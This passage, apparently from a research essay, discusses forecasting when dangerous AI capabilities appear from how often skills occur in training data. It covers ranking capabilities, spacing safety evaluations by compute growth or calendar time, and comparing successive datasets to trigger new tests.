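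Governments or developers could also gain more notice by slowing growth. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include risk assessments and limits on the speed of AI progress. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in release gives a developer time after a capability has appeared, but the model still exists inside the company, where someone could steal or misuse it. A limit on growth would give time before the capability appears. Slowing growth from ninefold to threefold would double the wait for every skill in the table.

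### Ranking capabilities

A forecaster can often say which of two skills will appear first, even without being able to say when either will appear. Suppose that both frequency estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, with 90% confidence, and that their errors are independent. If one skill seems three times as common as the other, there is a 71% chance that it really is more common. The chance is 88% if it seems ten times as common, and 99% if a hundred times. Differences in difficulty make the order less certain. If they add as much uncertainty as the frequencies do, the 88% falls to 79%.

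Ranking capabilities by when they are forecast to appear would be accurate enough to help a developer decide which tests to build first. Experts need a long time to write a good test for a dangerous capability, and a developer with a list of twenty possible capabilities can't prepare for all of them at once. A ranking works best for skills of the same kind, such as different classes of software flaw, because many of the counting errors then cancel.

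Forecasters can also use the ranking to improve the remaining forecasts each time a skill appears. If a model acquires the most common class of flaw at ten times the predicted compute, the forecaster has probably misjudged something that affects the whole list, such as the number of examples a model needs, and should delay the remaining predicted dates too. If a skill near the bottom of the list appears first, the forecaster should suspect that the developer has changed the data or that the skill needs less than it seemed to.

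### Spacing evaluations by the width of a jump

Early frameworks used growth in effective compute to decide when to test again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for testing at every doubling. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a target of testing at every sixfold increase. The developers chose these figures largely by judgement, and skill-frequency models are one way to check them.

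By the earlier equation, compute grows about 3.6-fold during a skill's transition if the skill starts at 0.1% of full strength, and about 1.9-fold if it starts at one millionth of full strength. The table gives the chance that the whole transition falls between two tests.

| Compute between tests | Skill starts at 0.1% of full strength | Skill starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0% | 11% |
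| 4 times | 9% | 55% |
| 6 times | 29% | 66% |
| 10 times | 45% | 73% |

A fourfold interval is therefore reasonable for the wider transition but not for the narrower one. Since nobody knows how narrow a real skill's transition is, a twofold interval seems safer for the most dangerous skills. Developers can test saved checkpoints from a large run, so this need not require training more models.

Spacing tests by the calendar has a different weakness, which is that tests can miss a transition if progress speeds up. Anthropic now publishes a general report on its models' risks every three to six months. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in six months, which is less than the width of the wider transition. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, and the chance of missing the whole transition rises from zero to 42%. Anthropic reduces this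 problem by also publishing an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the second rule depends on Anthropic noticing the change, which is hard if the new ability is narrow and nobody has tested for it.

### Watching for changes in the data

The most practical use may be to compare a planned dataset with the previous one. A developer who runs the same classifier over both can learn that demonstrations of a skill have tripled without knowing how common they are in either dataset, because errors shared by the two counts cancel in the ratio. This comparison avoids the largest source of uncertainty in a forecast.

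Under the assumptions used throughout, doubling the frequency of a skill has about the same effect as 3.8 times the compute. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase in compute should therefore also test for a skill after its frequency has roughly doubled, even if the new model is no larger than the old one. A rule based on compute alone would not trigger this test. The doubling could come from a new collection of security write-ups, synthetic exercises or a weaker data filter. For reinforcement learning, the frequency to compare between models is the share of training tasks in which the skill earns reward.

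The method would produce false alarms when additional examples of a skill do little to help the model learn it. Many new documents might repeat old ones, or the model might already have enough examples but lack the capacity to store the skill. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, which is cheap compared with a training run. Missed warnings are more serious, and the method would miss any skill that nobody thought to count.

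Researchers could try this without access to a company's private data. The Olmo models come in several generations with published training data. Researchers could count demonstrations of a few dozen harmless skills in each dataset, predict which skills should appear at a smaller scale in the next generation than in the previous one, and test those predictions on checkpoints saved during training.
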